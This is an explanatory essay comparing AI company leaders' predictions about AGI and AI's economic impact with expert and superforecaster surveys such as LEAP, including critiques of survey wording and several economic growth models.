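The heads of the AI companies used to predict AGI at fairly similar dates, in the late 2020s. *Do You Feel the AGI Yet?* describes how their answers diverged. Amodei had said AGI could arrive by the end of 2026, Hassabis thought it might take another decade, and Altman said it "kind of went whooshing by." All three were looking at much the same technology. Part of their disagreement must be about what "AGI" means, since someone who thinks it has arrived and someone who expects it in ten years could make identical predictions about what AI systems will do next year.

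Individual developers have changed their minds too. FutureSearch tracked the dates that prominent people gave and found that Amodei's moved later between 2025 and 2026. According to *Lấy ví dụ về một đứa trẻ 4 tuổi, "Bố già AI*, on the Vietnamese site CafeF, Meta's head of AI warned in late November 2026 that superintelligence would overtake people in a little over a year. But Michael Tontchev, who leads a safety testing team at the same company, had written in July that superhuman AI was likely within 3 to 10 years.

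Andrej Karpathy became an often-cited example of an AI developer who doubted short timelines to AGI. He was on the founding team of OpenAI, worked on self-driving at Tesla, and left OpenAI for the second time in 2024. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was about a decade away. He also said that "the models are not there" for AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) and that the industry was pretending otherwise.

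Andrej Karpathy's opinion of AI agents changed within months. In December 2025, after trying newer coding tools, he wrote, "I've never felt this much behind as a programmer." The Decoder's *Prominent AI researcher Andrej Karpathy picks Anthropic over former home OpenAI* describes him as amazed by the tools' progress. In May 2026 he joined Anthropic to use its model Claude to speed up the training of later models. Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents* reports that by October he was saying advanced AI could finish in weeks some tasks that would once have taken very experienced professionals years.

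Karpathy no longer holds all the views he expressed in 2025. He has plainly abandoned his low opinion of coding agents, though this does not by itself imply a new date for AGI. Even his old date was less sceptical than it sounded, because a decade from October 2025 is 2035, which falls within the period in which Amodei expects his medical revolution. Karpathy still distinguishes between what AI can do and how much it is used. He wrote in October 2026 that most professionals "still see only a modest uplift", while a small group experience "the vertigo of the curve going vertical".

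In a November 2026 debate, Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, and the researcher Ege Erdil disagreed about how soon AI would transform society but agreed that society needed a plan for it (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Kokotajlo thought there was a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at around 20%, and his median date for full automation was 2040.

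Nearly all these dates are for capabilities, so developers who agreed on the year AGI will arrive could still disagree about the third proposition, which is about impact.

### Disagreement about methods

The fourth proposition divides developers most openly, and Yann LeCun is its best-known opponent. He won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for work that modern AI depends on. While still Meta's chief AI scientist, he said that merely enlarging language models would not lead to human-level AI (Fortune, 2025). He now runs his own company, AMI Labs. In Paris in September 2026, he repeated that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence (Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*, 2026). In an interview for the Big Technology Podcast, he called Amodei's idea of a "country of geniuses" in a data centre complete nonsense (Xataka's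 *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun*).

LeCun supports his view with a calculation, which the Chinese site IT之家 set out in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). A typical large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which are roughly words. At three bytes each, this comes to a little under 100 terabytes, about all the text publicly available on the internet. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second to the brain, which comes to about 115 terabytes (16,000 × 3,600 × 2 megabytes). A small child has therefore taken in as much data through sight alone as the largest models take in from text. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence and that AI has to learn how the physical world works.

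The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't prove the conclusion. Bytes measure the volume of data, not how much anyone can learn from it. A child staring at a wall receives a great many bytes but learns little from them. People born blind get none of this visual data and still develop human intelligence, so its volume cannot be what matters. LeCun sometimes includes touch, which makes the argument somewhat better.

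A bigger problem is that developers no longer rely on text alone. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet data to grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain even the current rate of progress. They explain that recent gains in mathematics and programming came from letting models attempt problems and learn from whether they succeed. This works well where a computer can check the answer quickly, but it might not in biology, where the check may be a slow and expensive experiment. LeCun's opponents therefore accept part of his premise but disagree with him about how far the newer methods will extend.

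Some people inside the frontier laboratories also agree with him. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind has argued that language models cannot replace human genius because they lack its creative leaps, and that AI needs simulated worlds in which to develop physical intuition. Hassabis, the company's chief executive, thinks that AGI still requires several major advances. Both can expect AI to transform the world without believing that today's methods are sufficient.

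LeCun has a commercial interest too, since AMI Labs is developing an alternative to language models. He disputes that language models will reach human-level intelligence, but the leaders' comparison with electricity could be true even if he is right. A technology can add a percentage point a year to economic growth without being nearly as intelligent as a person, and electric motors came close to adding that much in the 1920s.

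## How do developers' forecasts compare with those of outside experts?

Outside experts often give their forecasts about AI in surveys, with dates and probabilities, while the leaders of AI companies give theirs in interviews and essays. A fair comparison would ask both groups the same question. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey comes closest to this. Its results can be used to compare industry staff with other experts and, more loosely, the whole panel with company leaders.

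### How LEAP works

Murphy and colleagues looked for the experts whom policymakers would be most likely to consult, and recruited them from four groups:

| Group | Members | Where they came from |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | Highly cited authors and writers of top-rated conference papers |
| AI industry | 76 | Contributors to leading models, staff of well-funded AI companies |
| Economists | 68 | Leading economists, especially those who study AI and new technology |
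| AI policy | 119 | Researchers at organisations such as RAND and Brookings |

The 339 experts each completed at least one of the first three surveys. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions. Each survey has five or six questions and takes the median expert 44 minutes and the median superforecaster 90 minutes.

Every question has fixed resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding what happened, which panelists see before they answer. For questions about quantities, they give a range as well as a middle estimate. For example, the median expert thought that generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, with a 25% chance of 9% or lower and a 25% chance of more than 28%.

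The institute pays experts $2,000 for a full year of surveys, plus prizes for accuracy. It bases the prizes on proper scoring rules, formulas that give forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. The standard example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely, and says so, expects a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% worsens the expected score to 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25.

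A chief executive who exaggerates in an interview faces no such penalty. But a prize is a weaker incentive when the answer won't be known for years, and LEAP's question about AI's overall impact concerns the end of 2040.

The experts who took part differed from the original list as a whole. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about catastrophic risks from AI, made up 14% of the list but 28% of respondents. Employees of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of the list but only 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by giving some answers more weight than others, and their main results barely changed. But weighting can only correct for traits that researchers have recorded, so it would not correct for any difference in views between laboratory employees who have time for a monthly survey and those who don't.

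Earlier surveys had narrower samples or looser questions. Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, have repeatedly surveyed researchers who publish at the main AI conferences. This sample makes it difficult to compare computer scientists with economists or policy researchers, and participants were paid for taking part rather than for being right. In the first survey, the researchers who replied had spent less time in the field and had fewer citations than those who did not, and both traits were associated with more optimistic views about when human-level AI would arrive. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked for opinions about AI's impact over the next twenty years, but not for forecasts that anyone could later check.

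### What the panel thinks of the electricity claim

In the first LEAP survey, in the summer of 2025, experts on average gave AI a 63% chance of reaching at least Level 8 on the Technological Richter Scale by 2040, and a 32% chance of reaching at least Level 9. The public's figures were 43% and 22%. The Forecasting Research Institute repeated the question in April and May 2026:

| | Level 8 | Level 9 | Level 10 | Level 9 or 10 |
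|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 35% | 24% | 11% | 35% |
| Superforecasters | 34% | 23% | 8.5% | 31.5% |

Electricity is at Level 8, so only the last column means that AI has exceeded electricity's class. The experts therefore think AI has about a 70% chance of at least reaching that class by 2040, but only about a 35% chance of exceeding it. A news report that experts expect AI to be as important as electricity would be correct, but the experts think Pichai's claim that AI is more profound than electricity probably won't prove true by 2040.

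The panel's probability that AI will have more impact than electricity must be between 35% and 70%. Level 8 covers a tenfold range of impact, so the probability depends on where electricity falls within that range. It would be almost 70% if electricity were at the very bottom, and 35% if electricity were at the very top. Electricity easily beat other Level 8 technologies in thezvi's polls, which suggests that it is near the top and that the panel's probability is closer to 35%.

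Between the two surveys, experts' probability for Level 8 or above rose by 7 percentage points, but only 3 of those points went to Levels 9 and 10. Superforecasters changed their forecasts more. Their most common choice for the likeliest outcome went from Level 7, the level of credit cards, in 2025 to Level 8 in 2026. Among people who answered both surveys, the average level superforecasters expected rose from 7.50 to 7.89, while the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

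Superforecasters, who have the best records, have thus moved to roughly where the experts were in 2025. Nobody knows yet what AI's impact will be in 2040, so this shift doesn't show that the experts were right. Some superforecasters may have learned from the same events as the experts. Others may have been influenced by the experts' answers, which they could have seen before giving their second forecast because the institute publishes each survey's results.

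Individual answers were also less stable than the averages. In nine months, about a quarter of the experts and superforecasters changed the level they expected by more than one point, and 11% moved down by that much. A full level is a factor of ten, so an individual expert's estimate of AI's place in history is too unstable to treat as a precise measurement.

The wording of the question may have affected the answers too. The question was about AI's "net impact on human society", whereas Silver ranks technologies by the size of their effects, good or bad. A panelist who expected enormous benefits and enormous harms might have subtracted the harms from the benefits and chosen a low level. Silver's examples of Level 10 also include AI taking control from humans, so the 11% that experts give to that level is partly a forecast of disaster.

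The experts also disagreed sharply with one another, which the averages don't show. Murphy and colleagues quote one expert who thought AI could rival the printing press and another who asked, "How does AI deliver things that humans want, like better, cheaper healthcare?" Across questions where panelists gave ranges, about half of the variation came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

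### Experts, superforecasters and the public

AI leaders sometimes suggest that people outside the field do not understand what is coming. LEAP gives this some support. Murphy and colleagues compared experts' and the public's forecasts on 68 questions where a higher or lower answer clearly implied faster or slower progress. The public expected less progress than experts on 71% of them, more on 21%, and about the same on the rest.

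The typical difference was fairly small, though. In a randomly chosen pair of one expert and one member of the public, the expert would have the more ambitious forecast about 58% of the time, ignoring ties. The public sample is so large that even small differences are statistically significant. On one of the broadest questions, about the general speed of AI progress, the public gave a higher figure than experts for the fastest scenario.

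Superforecasters were closer to the experts. Murphy and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups on 69% of the forecasts, and where the groups differed, superforecasters usually expected less progress. The median expert thought that self-driving vehicles would provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030, compared with 8% for superforecasters and 12% for the public. Drug discovery was the main exception. Superforecasters thought that drugs discovered with AI would bring in 45% of the revenue from newly approved drugs in 2040, compared with 25% for experts.

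By the spring of 2026, superforecasters had come to expect slightly faster progress than experts did on some AI capabilities. For example, the median superforecaster expected that by 2028 AI would complete 80% of software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert expected this by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2037.

People who expect AI to have a large impact don't necessarily expect a good one. In the same survey, 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public said that AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. On some subjects, experts were as pessimistic as the public. For example, about two-thirds of both groups thought that AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

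### How far the leaders are from the panel

The leaders expect AGI much sooner than the panel does. In January 2025 Amodei said that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". That same month Altman said AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. In August 2025 Hassabis expected something like AGI in 5 to 10 years, possibly at the lower end. Elon Musk has said there is about a 100% chance that AI will exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030.

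LEAP's median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance that it will happen by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Newspapers could easily report 2050 as the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not, but that would leave out the condition. Multiplying by the 80% gives rough overall probabilities:

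| Most panelists agree that AGI exists by | If it happens before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | about 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | about 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | about 60% |

On these figures, the panel gives less than a one-in-five chance to AGI arriving within any of the leaders' periods.

Part of this gap comes from the definition. The institute's definition of AGI requires a system to master 90% of the non-physical tasks in *every* mainly non-physical occupation. A system that surpassed almost every lawyer, programmer and accountant would not qualify if it could do only 85% of what a good diplomat does. Amodei's "almost all humans at almost all things" allows for such exceptions. Wording also affects forecasts more than it should. Researchers in the AI Impacts surveys gave different answers about automating all tasks and automating all occupations, although an occupation is made up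 of tasks. LEAP's question also requires most of the panel to agree that AGI exists, and persuading them might take years.

The definition can't explain all of the difference, because experts also doubted a looser description of the same future. The first survey described three scenarios for 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer by itself. In the "slow" one, AI is a capable assistant but does not transform anything. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance, which leaves about half for the "moderate" scenario in between.

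### What the 23% measured

The survey actually asked the experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. Their answers were therefore predicted vote shares, not probabilities, as titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. For example, a pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

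Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. She expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't, because people will disagree about what counts. Her best prediction of the share choosing "rapid" is 0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 35%. If she instead predicted a share of 23% with the same assumptions, she would believe rapid progress was only about 5% likely.

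Nobody can recover the experts' real probabilities in this way, because nobody knows what they assumed about one another or how many of them read the question correctly. At least one superforecaster, David Mathers, admitted that he had misread it. If most panelists made the same mistake and gave their own probability, the original report was right by accident. Otherwise, the experts' true average is probably below 23%, since even a panel that judged progress slow would contain a few people who disagreed. So if the error matters, it probably made the panel look closer to the leaders than it was.

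The institute corrected the wording after the complaint but defended the question. Ezra Karger, a LEAP author, argued that forecasters need a question that someone can score, but people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true. Asking what the panel will decide gives a definite answer. It also separates a stubborn forecaster's own views from a forecast of what everyone else will say. Karger added that the report had five main findings, each with several pieces of evidence, and that this error did not affect them much.

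This is a reasonable defence of including the question, but not of relying on it alone. As titotal replied, two people could both answer 50% for different reasons. One might think rapid progress is as likely as not and that the panel will recognise it, while the other might think the panel will choose at random. titotal recommends also asking for the probability directly, which would have distinguished them and would have added one line to the survey. titotal accepts that the rest of the report can stand.

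Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the error, also objected to the scenarios. Even the slow scenario includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site whose users tend to expect fast progress in AI, the median date for a reliable household robot was in the middle of 2032. Panelists who expected less progress than the slow scenario could still choose it as the best match, but calling so much progress "slow" may have encouraged panelists to raise their expectations. This too would make the panel look closer to the leaders than it was.

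### If progress is rapid

Two surveys from the middle of 2026 separate doubts about capability from doubts about impact. The institute asked panelists to suppose that AI progress by 2030 had been slow, and then that it had been rapid, and to predict what would follow. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The table combines answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026):

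| Median expert's forecast | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Annual deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 (2.5 million in 2023) | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| American life expectancy in 2100 (79 in 2023) | 85 | 95 |
| Chance of an AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These would be enormous changes, but they fall far short of the cures for most major diseases and the doubled lifespans that Amodei describes. Even assuming that AI will surpass the best people by 2030, the median expert expects three old diseases to still kill half a million people a year two decades later. Life expectancy would rise by 16 years, or about a fifth, over most of a century.

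So persuading these experts that the leaders are right about capability would remove only part of the disagreement, because the experts also have lower estimates of how widely AI will be adopted and how much effect it will have. Many of them explained that people die of these diseases because of poverty and weak health systems, which a new drug does not fix. One panelist argued more generally that the economy may contain thousands of bottlenecks that nobody will notice until everything else speeds up. The panelist compared them to the Suez Canal, where a blockage would become much more expensive if world shipping suddenly increased.

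AI's economic impact could still match electricity's in the experts' rapid scenario. Their median forecast for that scenario is that advanced economies will grow 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% recently. Crafts credited electricity with less than 1 percentage point of growth a year, even in the 1920s. Many panelists could therefore accept the comparison with electricity if they expected rapid progress, but still reject Hassabis's much larger claim about the Industrial Revolution.

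The panel's forecasts also allow a rough comparison with the internet. Economists sometimes measure the value of a free service by asking how much money people would want in return for giving it up. Experts expected American users to want about $450 to go without AI chatbots for a month in 2026, or $5,400 a year. In similar experiments in 2019, people valued search engines at about $17,500 a year, email at $8,400 and digital maps at $3,600. If progress is rapid, experts expect the figure for AI to reach about $18,000 a year by 2030, roughly the same as for search. The Forecasting Research Institute warns that the amounts are not directly comparable because the studies used different methods. The amounts are also averages, which a few devoted users can raise a lot.

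Panelists expected life satisfaction to change very little. On a scale from 0 to 10, the world average was 5.44 in 2025, and most groups expected about 5.5 or 5.6 in 2040 whether or not AI progress was rapid. Many forecasters noted that a financial crisis and a pandemic had hardly moved this average either, so it may be a poor test of a technology's importance.

Experts took the leaders' warnings of harm seriously. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public gave 35%. Part of the gap between the leaders and outside opinion therefore comes from the public, which considers such harm less likely than experts and superforecasters do.

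### Do industry staff differ from other experts?

Murphy and colleagues also used the 68 forecasts to compare the four groups of experts with one another. Comparing each of the six pairs of groups on every forecast gave 408 comparisons, of which only 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about 20. On this evidence, industry staff do not differ systematically from economists.

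The strength of this evidence depends partly on how many industry staff it covers, and the published counts differ because they measure different things. Murphy and colleagues report 76 industry members when they classify people by current job, but 57 when they classify people by the list on which the researchers first found them. A computer scientist who was found on a list of academic authors but now works at an AI company counts only toward the 76. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) also gives the number 57, but for the industry professionals who completed that particular survey, along with 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 97 policy researchers.

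Only 57 of the 1,640 people on the industry list took part, or about 3.5%, compared with about 8.5% for computer scientists and economists and 11% for policy researchers. The tests of group differences also used unweighted answers, so they did not correct for the shortage of people from the top laboratories.

With groups this small, a real difference can easily go undetected. If industry staff were more ambitious than each of the other groups by as much as experts are more ambitious than the public (the 58-to-42 split), a single comparison would detect this only about a third of the time, given the numbers who completed the second survey. But half of the 408 comparisons involve industry, and if the difference existed in all of them, there should have been around 80 significant results in total rather than the 32 observed. A difference half as large would produce about 35. This calculation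 is rough because the same people answered many of the questions, so their answers are related. It suggests that LEAP is good evidence against a large, general gap between industry staff and other experts, but is compatible with a small one.

LEAP is weaker evidence about the claim that AI will exceed electricity. For the Technological Richter Scale, Murphy and colleagues compared the probabilities each group gave to Level 8 *or above*, so they tested whether the groups disagreed about AI matching electricity's class. Two groups could give the same probability to Level 8 or above while one put most of it on Level 8 and the other on Level 10. This question also accounts for only a few of the 408 comparisons, so a large disagreement about it would hardly affect the total.

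Most of the industry group are not known to work at frontier AI companies. Only 20 of the 76 worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and Nvidia mainly makes chips. Some of the others worked at smaller model companies or at AI businesses that had raised a lot of money. If the 20 people at the five named companies gave Level 9 or above a 55% chance and the other 56 gave it 35%, the industry group's average would be only about 40%. That average would be 5 points away from the other experts' forecast, even though the forecast from the 20 would be 20 points away.

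The result therefore cannot show that staff at the frontier companies agree with economists. But it does make it less likely that the leaders are confident simply because anyone who works in AI comes to expect a transformation within a few years. Many of the panel's industry members are accomplished researchers, and as a group they seem to expect roughly what academics expect.

Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot directly compare the leaders' remarks with LEAP's questions. A leader who tells an interviewer that AI will be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution may think this is 90% or 40% likely, and an expert who gives Level 9 or above a 35% chance might sound just as confident on a podcast. The leaders could clear this up by answering the survey's question, dividing 100% among Silver's levels for 2040.

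## Does building AI give knowledge of its economic effects?

People who work at frontier AI companies know some things months before anyone else. They use models that the public has not seen, read the results of internal tests, and know when their company plans to train its next system and with how much computing power. If this private knowledge explains why company leaders expect so much more from AI than most outside experts do, outsiders have a good reason to defer to them. The strength of that reason depends on how far ahead developers are and what their knowledge is about.

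### How far ahead developers are

Two disclosures from the autumn of 2026 give a rough idea of the lead. On 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. OpenAI had used the same model for a claim it made in September about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI's staff had therefore seen what the model could do at least a month before outsiders could read most of its work.

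Also in September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research its model Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share was under 1% in February and 26% in August. Outsiders learned the August figure within weeks but the February figure about seven months late, and until then they couldn't tell how quickly the share was rising.

These cases suggest a lead of one to seven months. The typical lead could be longer, because in both cases the company decided to publish, and outsiders cannot count the results that companies keep private.

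Outsiders also cannot fully check what the companies disclose. Mathematicians can check a proof, and many of OpenAI's manuscripts came with versions that a computer can verify line by line. But mathematicians cannot see how many problems the model failed to solve or how much the successes cost. Anthropic's index is even harder to check because the company used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude had led.

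Seeing models a few months early can matter a great deal for a capability forecast, as the jump from 1% to 26% shows. It matters much less for the claim that AI will exceed electricity, which concerns the 2030s. Early access also doesn't explain well why a disagreement would last for years. Amodei published his predictions about medicine in October 2024, and anyone can now use better models than those he had seen by then. Yet in spring 2026, the experts in the LEAP survey still gave AI only about a 35% chance of exceeding electricity's class by 2040.

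Developers also have some private knowledge about adoption, such as how many customers use their systems, for what kinds of work, and how much they pay. But a company that sells AI to a law firm can see the firm's requests without seeing whether the firm finishes more cases or its clients pay less. To estimate the effect on the economy, developers have to rely on the same statistics and economic reasoning as everyone else.

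### Asking about the economy separately

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, tried to separate people's beliefs about AI's capabilities from their beliefs about its economic effects. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they asked for forecasts of the American economy, first without any assumption about AI's progress and then assuming that AI had reached a particular level by the end of 2030. The survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios much like those in LEAP's first survey. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs of up to five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can. In the rapid one, no freelance programmer can outperform AI.

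A capability counts only if a system can do the work as reliably as a professional, for no more than the professional's salary. The scenarios describe only what AI can do, so participants had to judge how widely people would use it.

The table gives the average probability that each group assigned to moderate or rapid progress, and the median forecasts of annual GDP growth. In the last four columns, "2030" means the average for 2025–2029 and "2050" the average for 2045–2049.

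| Group | People | Moderate or rapid progress | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | If rapid, 2030 | If rapid, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 61.4% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 52 | 62.0% | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 55.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Public | 401 | 59.1% | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

Every group thought AI would probably make at least moderate progress by 2030 but still expected growth to stay close to its recent rate of 2.4%. Economists were a little more optimistic than most official and private forecasters. Eight of the nine other forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected for 2025–2029 were between 1.9% and 2.1%.

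*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, gives the economists' reasons why capable AI might change so little. They pointed out that electrification, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also expected an ageing population, trade wars and lower immigration to cancel out some of AI's benefit, and noted that power stations and data centres take years to build. Several observed that no developed economy had sustained growth of 10% or more.

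The economists forecast substantially more growth when they assume rapid AI progress. Their figures imply that the American economy would be 25% larger by 2050 in the rapid scenario than in their general forecast. Their median forecast for growth in 2045–2049 is 2.0% if progress is slow and 3.5% if it is rapid. The 1.5-point difference is not a growth-accounting estimate of AI's contribution, because a world with rapid AI progress would probably differ in other ways too. But like LEAP's forecasts for rapid progress, it would make AI's effect similar to electricity's and far smaller than Hassabis's claim about the Industrial Revolution.

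### What employees of AI companies expect

In the rapid scenario, AI experts expect growth of 5.3% by 2050, compared with 3.5% for economists. Only 27 of the 52 AI experts work in industry, and the other 25 are policy researchers, mostly at think tanks. Karger and colleagues combine the two groups in their main results, so the 5.3% is not a forecast by company employees alone, and the gap is not simply between people who build AI and people who study the economy.

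The industry group is also broader than the frontier companies. Of roughly 2,200 invitations to industry staff, about four in five went to well-funded AI businesses and the rest to companies with leading models. Only 30 of those invited, about 1.4%, completed the survey. The Forecasting Research Institute calls the 69 economists in the sample "leading economists", but only two came from the category of well-known economists, which includes Nobel laureates.

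When explaining their productivity forecasts, industry staff mentioned diminishing returns from AI more often than economists or policy researchers did. If working on AI simply made people more enthusiastic about it, we would expect industry staff to mention diminishing returns less often.

The AI experts also disagreed with each other more than the economists did. In the rapid scenario, a quarter of the AI experts expected growth of at least 10% a year by 2050, while another quarter expected 3.1% or less. The middle half of the economists' forecasts ranged from 3.0% to 4.5%.

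The difference between technical people and economists does seem real, though. When LEAP's panelists answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026, the median for the rapid scenario in 2050 was 5.5% among computer scientists and 4.0% among economists. The computer scientists may have a better idea of what a machine that surpasses the best people could do. They may also know less about why economies respond slowly to inventions, which would explain the numbers equally well.

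### What the experts disagree about

Suppose two economists expect different growth rates because one thinks AI will become far more capable. A developer with private knowledge could help settle their disagreement. The developer would be much less useful if the economists expected equally capable AI but disagreed about how it would affect growth.

Karger and colleagues tested which kind of disagreement matters more by using variance, a standard measure of how spread out a set of numbers is. The calculation has four steps:

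1. Each economist gives a middle forecast for growth, a low one with a 10% chance that growth will be lower still, and a high one with a 10% chance that it will be higher. The researchers fit a bell curve to these three numbers, once for the general forecast and once for the rapid scenario.
2. They use the economist's probability of rapid progress to work out what the general forecast implies about growth if progress is *not* rapid. This merges the slow and moderate scenarios.
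3. They combine all the economists' curves into one large distribution and measure its variance.
4. They divide the variance among its four possible sources.

For growth in 2025–2029, the result was:

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Differences between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
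| Differences between economists about how likely each scenario is | 0.3% |

Only the second and fourth rows measure disagreement between people. The second is more than 50 times as large as the fourth, so these economists' growth forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about what AI of a given capability would do. The gap between the two rows is similar for 2050, at 19.4% and 0.3%.

The table also shows how much of the variance a developer's knowledge could remove. If a developer knew for certain whether progress would be rapid and could prove it, the last two rows would disappear. The other two, which make up about 95% of the variance, would on average remain.

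The method can produce the opposite result. In the paper's invented example, one forecaster gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects it to bring 8% growth, while the other gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% growth. Both expect growth of a little over 2% otherwise. Disagreement about the scenarios' probabilities then accounts for 11% of the variance, and disagreement about growth within a scenario accounts for only about 3%.

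An important limitation is that disagreement about capability has little effect on the economists' growth forecasts partly because they think capability has little effect on growth. They do disagree about capability. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario less than a 17% chance, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. But the figures imply that on average they expected growth to be only about 1 percentage point higher with rapid progress than without it. If they had expected a difference of 10 points, the 0.3% would have been about 100 times larger relative to the rest, and disagreement about capability would have outweighed disagreement about economics by roughly two to one.

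Merging the slow and moderate scenarios also hides some disagreement about capability, but probably not much. The economists' median growth forecasts for the two scenarios differ by only 0.6 points, which could explain perhaps one or two of the 16 points in the second row. A more serious problem is that people who assume "rapid" progress may imagine different AI systems. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this, although most participants seem to have imagined similar ones, judging by their written explanations.

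The economist Tom Cunningham had reached the opposite conclusion in *Forecasts of AI and Economic Growth* (2025), arguing that forecasters mostly agree about the economics and disagree about how quickly AI will improve. Both conclusions could be right, because they may describe different groups of forecasters. Karger and colleagues concede that their sample may leave out people in the industry with the most extreme beliefs about capability. Their result is good evidence about why economists disagree with each other, but weaker evidence about why economists disagree with Amodei or Hassabis.

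### Three models of growth

The economists' arguments become clearer in the models that they use. The most pessimistic well-known estimate is from Daron Acemoglu, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He calculates that realistic adoption of AI in the near term would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. His approach comes down to a multiplication:

Gain in productivity ≈ share of the economy's work that AI makes cheaper × average saving on that work

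In round numbers, if AI makes 5% of the work 15% cheaper, productivity rises by 0.75%, or about 0.075 percentage points a year over ten years. Acemoglu's estimate is low because he thinks most of the tasks AI can now help with are not worth much, or that AI cannot yet do them reliably.

Larger assumed inputs produce larger estimates. In *AI and Growth* (2024), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate a gain of 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year, depending on how many tasks businesses can profitably automate and how quickly they do so. By the same arithmetic, making 20% of the work 40% cheaper would add about 0.8 points a year for a decade, close to electricity's contribution in the 1920s. Aghion and Bunel add that the gains would probably be temporary unless AI also automated the production of new ideas.

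In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2024), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu consider AI that can replace human labour in general, rather than help with a list of existing tasks. In a standard growth model, if workers earn 60% of income, doubling the number of machines but not workers raises output by only about 32%, because each worker has to look after more machines. If companies can also manufacture AI workers, they can double both, which doubles output. The extra output pays for more AI workers. If some of these do research, technology also improves, and each round of growth is faster than the last.

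Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly 50% if someone builds such AI. They also discuss what might prevent that growth, including regulation and physical limits.

The models differ mainly on how much of the economy's work AI can take over. If people still have to do some essential work, that work eventually limits everything else. Economists call a version of this Baumol's cost disease. As technology makes some things very cheap, people spend a growing share of their money on other things, so further progress in the cheap things adds less and less to economic growth.

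The table shows how much AI's economic effect depends on the work that AI doesn't make cheaper. It assumes that AI makes the other work 100 times cheaper over 25 years and that the economy needs every kind of work in fixed proportions.

| Share of work that becomes 100 times cheaper | Output multiplied by | Extra growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.4 percentage points |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.8 percentage points |
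| 90% | 9.2 | 9.3 percentage points |
| 99% | 50 | 17 percentage points |

At 50%, AI would be a very successful general-purpose technology, while at 90% it would be unprecedented. The assumption of fixed proportions is very restrictive, since people often replace expensive things with cheaper ones, and relaxing it would raise the figures.

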